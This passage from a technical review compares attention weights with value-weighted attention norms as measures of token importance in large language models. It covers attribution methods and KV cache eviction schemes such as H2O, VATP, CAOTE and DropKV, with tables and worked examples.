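In the 8B model, the first token receives 71% of the attention weight but supplies 14% of the output by contribution weight. The norm alone lowers its share to 15.9%, so vector length accounts for nearly all of the drop. In the 1B model, the first token's share is larger by contribution weight (24.3%) than by norm (14.7%), although Cunningham and Muça Cirone write that contribution weights reduce it further than norms do.

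The figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical, which may be a copying error. The paper's entropy figures do differ between the two models, for example 2.22 against 2.30 for norms.

The row for norms is also hard to compare with the other two. According to the formula, it averages α‖f(x)‖ over heads and positions without dividing by the total for all tokens. If Cunningham and Muça Cirone computed it this way, 0.159 is a length rather than a share, and doubling every vector in the model would double it. The contribution weights are shares, but positive and negative values can cancel, so an average of 0.142 could combine heads in which the first token has a strong positive effect with others in which it has a strong negative one.

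### Learning how far to trust each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, took a different approach to the comparison between heads. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights without value vectors, but gives each head a coefficient that reflects how well its weights predict the effect of removing text. The score of a source (a token or a sentence) is

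score = Σ_h θ_h a_h

where a_h is the attention weight that head h gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer, θ_h is the head's coefficient, and the sum covers all heads in all layers.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each, removed a random half of the sources. They then chose the coefficients that made the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate most closely with the logit of the original answer's probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. They removed sources by masking them from attention in every layer and head, which amounts to evicting them.

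In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends to the three field-goal distances, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 can ignore those two heads, which a plain average would weight equally with the first.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell after removing the five top-ranked sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each new text, which needs at least 32 runs per text to get similar results. Average attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where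 AT2 still worked. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

These results show that attention weights can be good evidence of a token's effect once one knows which heads to trust. If all ordinary tokens in a head have transformed vectors of about the same length C_h, the attention norm is approximately C_h α, which is an AT2 score with C_h in place of the learned coefficient. AT2 can learn any other coefficient, including a negative one, and can discount a head with long vectors if later layers don't use them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test norms, so it is unknown how much better a learned coefficient is than C_h.

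The comparison also leaves out the beginning-of-text token, where norms help most, because when AT2 attributes an answer to a supplied document, the sources are parts of that document.

### Other tests of norms on current models

Few other researchers have compared norms directly with weights on large language models. Ogasa and Arase (2025) did so in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, where they built a detector for unsupported statements. They used RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 responses from six language models in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. They ran Llama-3-8B on each response together with its source text and gave a small classifier three features for each token and head: the average attention the token received, how evenly that attention was spread, and how evenly the token's own attention to other tokens was spread. They computed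 these features once from raw weights and once from attention norms. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Task | Weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.3 | 55.6 |
| Turning data into text | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| Summarising news | 42.7 | 44.5 |

Norms did slightly better than weights on summaries and slightly worse on questions. With only the first feature, the two were within half a point of each other on the last two tasks. On questions, norms had an F1 of 45.9 and weights 54.6, but the precision and recall given for weights (46.8 and 54.7) imply an F1 of 50.4, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

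Norms had little opportunity to improve the classifier in this design. Its first layer can rescale each head's features, so it can learn a head's typical vector length without being given the norms, much as AT2 learns a coefficient. The features also cover only attention among response tokens, which excludes the sink at the start of the prompt. Finally, a score that helps detect false statements needn't predict what happens when tokens are removed.

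Mudarisov and colleagues removed whole heads instead of tokens. They grouped heads by the source that usually ranked highest by weight times value norm, then measured how much the model's predictions suffered when they removed heads in an order based on these groups. In Llama-2-7B, this order was the best of those they tried when most heads stayed, but simpler rules could beat it when they removed many. In Mistral-7B, random removal was sometimes as good or better. In Gemma-7B, they had to protect a single head in the first layer to get comparable results. The experiment provides little evidence about norms themselves, because they ordered the groups, and the heads within each group, by the measured effect of removing single heads.

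Researchers continue to use norms without such tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector and by the head's effect on the answer. To measure that effect, it replaces the head's output on an altered prompt with the head's output on the original prompt. The paper therefore uses the norm to compare tokens within a head, and an experiment to determine how much the head matters.

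Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, accounts for direction in another way. It takes the dot product of a token's weighted value vector with the gradient of the predicted word's score, and counts negative results as zero. The gradient is the direction in which changing the attention output would raise that score fastest. In the four-token example, if later layers respond only to the second coordinate and the gradient is (0, 1), word B scores 0.4 and all other tokens score 0. B's contribution weight, by contrast, is 0 because the attention output has no second coordinate.

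(Grad-ELLM doesn't use ordinary attention weights. It rescales the similarity between query and key to run from 0 to 1 across the text, because softmax weights concentrate too much on a few tokens.)

Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These included last-layer attention weights, value zeroing and several gradient scores, but not attention norms. Grad-ELLM did well at finding words whose removal changes the prediction. No method was consistently best at finding a small set of words that preserves the prediction.

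## Choosing which cached tokens to discard

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key–value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Each token adds one key and one value vector for every key–value head in every layer, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key–value heads, and each vector has 128 entries. Caching one token therefore takes 65,536 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.1 GB cache for a reasoning model of this size that writes 32,000 tokens to solve a maths problem. In Phi-3-mini, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens needs about 48 GB, according to *DropKV* (Zhang and colleagues), while the model itself needs only 7 GB.

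Eviction is a practical test of an importance score because the model has to continue without the discarded tokens. The score also has to predict which tokens will matter later, since the model evicts tokens before it computes future queries.

### Attention sums, with and without value norms

H2O, a method from 2023, scores each cached token by the total attention weight it has received so far:

S_k = Σ_{j≥k} α_jk

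Here α_jk is the attention weight from token j to token k. H2O fills part of the cache with the highest-scoring tokens and the rest with the most recent ones. The sum is biased towards early tokens because more queries can attend to them. If every query in a text of 1,000 tokens spread its attention evenly, the token at position 10 would score about 4.7 and the token at position 900 about 0.1. Scissorhands, a similar method, counts only the weights from recent queries.

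Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need*, multiplied these scores by the length of the value vector, a method they call value-aware token pruning (VATP):

I_k = S_k · ‖v_k‖₁

The subscript means that they measure a vector's length by adding up the absolute values of its entries. Their score is the attention norm summed over queries, except that it measures length this way and uses the value vector before multiplication by the output matrix.

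The tests of VATP used LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5-7B on 16 English tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks such as question answering, summarisation and code completion. The cache held half as many tokens as the prompt. Adding value norms improved H2O on 12 tasks with each model, and improved Scissorhands on 13 tasks with LLaMA2 and 14 with Vicuna. The table gives averages over the 16 published task scores.

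| Method | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 32.7 | 31.8 |
| H2O | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| H2O with value norms | 32.2 | 31.5 |
| Scissorhands | 31.7 | 29.7 |
| Scissorhands with value norms | 32.4 | 31.3 |

The gains are small (0.4 to 1.6 points), but they recover between half and three quarters of what the models lost when the cache was halved. In Vicuna, over 40% of the gain over H2O comes from one task, TriviaQA, where the score rises from 79.1 to 86.6. The type of norm also affects the scores. On four question-answering tasks with LLaMA2, H2O averages 27.1 without value norms, 27.7 with Euclidean length and 28.0 with the sum of absolute values.

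#### The exception for the first tokens

VATP always keeps the first 20 tokens in LLaMA2 and the first 40 in Vicuna, whatever their scores. Guo and colleagues added this rule because models break down without their attention sinks, which have value vectors close to zero and so could score low enough to be discarded.

However, a sink with a large attention weight would usually be kept without the rule. Suppose a prompt has 4,000 tokens, the first token gets an average weight of 0.7, and its value vector is one-twentieth as long as the others. Its attention sum is 2,800, which falls to 140 when multiplied by its relative length. The other tokens share the remaining 1,200, or about 0.3 each. The first token would score as low as an average token only in heads that give it about 0.5% of their attention, and evicting it there does little harm. The rule is necessary only if the sink's value vector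 is far shorter than one-twentieth of the usual length.

The rule also protects many tokens that aren't sinks. Guo and colleagues observed two sinks per text, typically the first token and the first period or line break. The other protected tokens are the opening words of the prompt, which may include instructions. Plain H2O and Scissorhands didn't get this protection, and Guo and colleagues don't report results for the protection without value norms. Some of VATP's advantage may therefore come from protecting these tokens rather than from using value norms.

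### Two studies in which value norms helped little

Akulov, Sana and colleagues (*KVCompose*, 2025) tried using value norms, the lengths of tokens' value vectors, but decided against them. Their method starts from the largest attention weight that a token gets from any query. They found that value norms vary by a factor of up to about 100, so they tried multiplying each weight by the token's value norm, computed either before or after applying the output matrix. They tested this on a tenth of a benchmark with 6,500 questions about texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

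Using value norms as well as attention weights brought modest gains for Qwen models in some configurations and a clear loss for Llama-3.1-8B, though Akulov and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers. They kept attention weights alone for KVCompose, which could discard 79.8% of the cache on average before accuracy fell by a fifth, compared with 61.1% for the next-best method, TOVA. KVCompose also divides the cache between layers in a new way, so its lead isn't evidence against value norms.

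*DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) compares H2O with and without value norms, with 60% of the cache discarded. The table gives word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1) for the summarisation tasks and the percentage of exact answers for the others.

| Task and model | Full cache | H2O | H2O with value norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of arXiv papers, Gemma-7B | 39.1 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
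| Summaries of government reports, Gemma-7B | 37.6 | 26.8 | 27.0 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma-7B | 55 | 12 | 13 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | 47 | 46 |
| Qasper, Gemma-7B | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Qasper, Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 54 | 58 |

The largest gain was four questions out of 100, on Qasper. Dividing the same amount of cache unevenly between layers had a much larger effect, raising Llama's score on HotpotQA from 47 to 67.

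### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Guo and colleagues | Akulov and colleagues | Dehghanighobadi and Fischer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | Sum of weights | Largest weight | Sum of weights |
| Heads | Scored separately | Partly averaged | Combined before scoring |
| Length of value vector | Sum of absolute values | Before or after output matrix | Sum of absolute values or Euclidean |
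| First tokens | 20 or 40 always kept | No exception described | No exception described |

The effect of value norms on sinks depends on the base score. If the score is a sum, a sink collects weight from thousands of queries, which easily makes up for its short value vector. KVCompose uses the maximum weight instead, which can't exceed 1. If the sink's value vector is 20 times shorter than the others, its score is at most 0.05 when the other norms are set to 1, so any other token that gets a weight of 0.1 from a single query ranks above it. Value norms could therefore push the sink out of a small cache, which would explain the loss in Llama-3.1-8B. But Akulov and colleagues don't report which tokens the model discarded, and this explanation doesn't account for the gains in Qwen models, which also have sinks.

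KVCompose also ranks tokens from all layers together to decide how much cache each layer gets. Unlike attention weights, value norms differ in scale between layers. If one layer's value vectors are ten times as long as another's, multiplying attention weights by value norms shifts cache to that layer even if its tokens are no more important. Using value norms only to rank tokens within a head, and attention weights to divide the cache between layers, would avoid this.

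Combining heads before scoring a token means that each head's weight is no longer matched with its own value vector. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 in one head, and a weight of 0.01 and a length of 2 in another. Its attention norms add up to 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Multiplying the average weight (0.255) by the average length (1.05) and doubling the result for the two heads gives 0.54, nearly eight times too much. This error matters most for tokens with large weights and short vectors, which are the tokens where norms should help. Guo and colleagues avoided this by scoring each head separately, but their method doesn't directly apply to most current models, in which several query heads share one value vector.

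The comparison in *DepthKV* has another weakness. Its formula scores each token by adding up the attention weights from later tokens only, so the last token of the prompt scores zero and the tokens just before it score little more. Multiplying by a value norm can't change a score of zero. The original H2O protects recent tokens, but Dehghanighobadi and Fischer describe no such protection. Their HotpotQA prompts end with the question, so the model may have lost part of it whether or not the scores included value norms.

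### What the attention norm leaves out

Evicting token k changes a head's output y by α_k/(1 − α_k) · ‖f(x_k) − y‖, whereas the attention norm is α_k‖f(x_k)‖. The norm does not account for how the other tokens' weights increase after eviction, and it measures the distance of f(x_k) from zero instead of from y.

The difference also arises without sinks. Suppose a text repeats a statement ten times. Each copy has a weight of 0.09 and the same transformed vector f, and one other token has a weight of 0.10 and the transformed vector g. Both vectors have length 1, so the attention norms are 0.09 and 0.10, which makes a copy look almost as important as the other token. But the output is 0.9f + 0.1g. Evicting one copy changes it by about 0.01‖f − g‖, while evicting the other token changes it by 0.1‖f − g‖, about ten times as much.

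Cai and colleagues found a similar problem in reasoning models, which often repeat their own conclusions. Repeated passages attract a lot of attention, so SnapKV, which scores tokens by the attention they get from the last few queries, fills the cache with copies. Their method, R-KV, lowers a token's score if its key resembles many others. On a set of competition maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model using R-KV matched its full-cache accuracy with 10% of the cache.

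Single-token eviction errors can also be misleading when many tokens are evicted at once. In the example, the last of the ten copies has to stay, and evicting the other nine changes the output by 0.43‖f − g‖, almost five times the sum of their separate errors.

#### When the norm is a fair approximation

The attention norm is close to the eviction error when a token's weight is small and the output is short compared with the transformed vectors. This is common in long texts, because an average of many vectors pointing in different directions is short.

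If the value vectors in a head have equal lengths and equal angles between them, those of tokens with very small weights are all about equally far from the head's output. Weights, attention norms and eviction errors then give the same ranking, so the norm adds no information beyond the weight. The norm helps only where value vectors differ substantially in length.

An upper bound on the error gives the norm some further support. Let M be the total weight of the tokens that stay, K the sum of their attention norms, and C the sum for all tokens. Eviction removes vectors whose lengths add up to C − K, and stretches the remaining contributions by a factor of 1/M. The triangle inequality then gives

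error ≤ (C − K) + (1/M − 1)K = C − (2 − 1/M)K

*CriticalKV* (2025) derives a bound from the same quantities, attention weights and the lengths of f(x). If the kept tokens hold more than half of the attention, choosing those with the largest attention norms makes the bound as low as possible for a given M. But if a sink with a weight of 0.7 is discarded, M is at most 0.3, the sign of the last term changes, and a larger K raises the bound. Attention norms are therefore a reasonable way to choose among the other tokens once the most heavily weighted ones are certain to be kept. VATP's exception for the first tokens ensures this when the sinks are among them.

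### Scores that estimate the error directly

In CAOTE, Goel and colleagues use the eviction error as the score and combine it with existing methods. In Llama-3.1-8B with a cache of 2,048 tokens, CAOTE raised H2O's average on LongBench from 16.9 to 33.3. It raised TOVA, which uses only the weights from the latest query, from 37.5 to 38.2, and SnapKV from 39.6 to 40.1. The full cache scored 49.2. The large gain was therefore over a very weak baseline, and the gains over better methods are about as small as VATP's.

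The formula was also only an approximation in these tests. It is exact for one token and one query, but Goel and colleagues evicted up to 128 tokens at a time, and for H2O they replaced α with H2O's score, rescaled to sum to 1. A faster version replaces the output y with the plain average of all the value vectors. With SnapKV it scored slightly higher than the original (40.7 against 40.1), so the precise value of y doesn't seem to matter much.

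DropKV computes the error for each of the last few queries and adds up the squares. It makes no exception for sinks, which usually get high scores anyway because their large weights raise the factor α/(1 − α). The errors of different tokens can cancel, which makes finding the best set of tokens to evict NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank tokens one by one. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best possible if the weights are small and the differences y − f(x) point roughly the same way.

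For candidate tokens in three models with 128,000-token texts, the condition on directions held in 77% to 91% of the cases checked. The guaranteed factor was typically 10 to 12, which is too loose to be reassuring. But in an exhaustive search over small sets of tokens, the error from ranking tokens individually was at most 16% above the lowest possible error in the median case.

#### From the layer's output to the prediction

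Even an exact eviction error measures only the change in the attention output. In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026) estimate how eviction changes the model's next-token probabilities. They calculate the change in each layer's attention output, sum these changes, and use a linear approximation to convert the total into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. A cache entry's importance is the KL divergence between the probabilities before and after eviction. This estimate ignores how later layers respond to changes in earlier ones.

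The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B with 90% of the cache discarded. RULER tests retrieval and aggregation, here in texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Method | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 47.3 | 75.0 |
| SnapKV | 29.5 | 28.8 |
| Expected Attention | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| CAOTE | 37.8 | 40.6 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 41.8 | 52.5 |

Expected Attention predicts the attention from future queries and, according to Akulov and colleagues, multiplies it by the value norm. It does slightly worse than CAOTE here, but slightly better on LongBench when only half of the cache is discarded (46.9 against 46.4). The comparison doesn't isolate the value norm, because the two methods also estimate attention differently. Predicting the effect on the output probabilities helps most clearly when little of the cache remains. With half of it discarded, Hwang and colleagues' method scores 47.0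 on LongBench, almost the same as Expected Attention, and needs more computation to choose the tokens.

### Short keys and short value vectors

Other research uses the length of the key vector instead of the value vector. *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (Devoto, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that tokens with short keys often get large attention weights. Its method therefore discards the tokens with the longest keys, which requires no attention weights. *Q-Filters* (Godey et al., 2025) reports that this rule can halve the cache.

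A short key can attract more attention than a long one because the dot product of a query and a key is ‖q‖‖k‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. When the cosine is negative, a longer key makes the dot product more negative. For example, suppose a query of length 4 has a cosine of −0.5 with two keys of lengths 2 and 6, each with 16 entries. After division by √16, the dot products are −1 and −3, so the short key gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as the long one. With a positive cosine, the long key would get more. Godey et al. attribute the rule's success to queries and keys each clustering around preferred directions. They propose measuring keys along the relevant direction instead of by length alone.

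*HashEvict* (2024) confirms that short keys correlate with high attention across different prompts. However, its method, which also keeps some tokens with medium attention, handled a wider range of tasks than keeping only the tokens with the shortest keys. Devoto and colleagues note that the correlation is weak in some layers and that one can skip eviction there.

A short key is therefore a reason to keep a token, because it often indicates a large α, while a short value vector is a reason to discard it, because it reduces the attention norm. Guo and colleagues suggest combining the two lengths, which would approximate the attention norm without computing attention weights. This score would still have the attention norm's weakness in eviction, because neither length indicates how far the token's vector is from the output.
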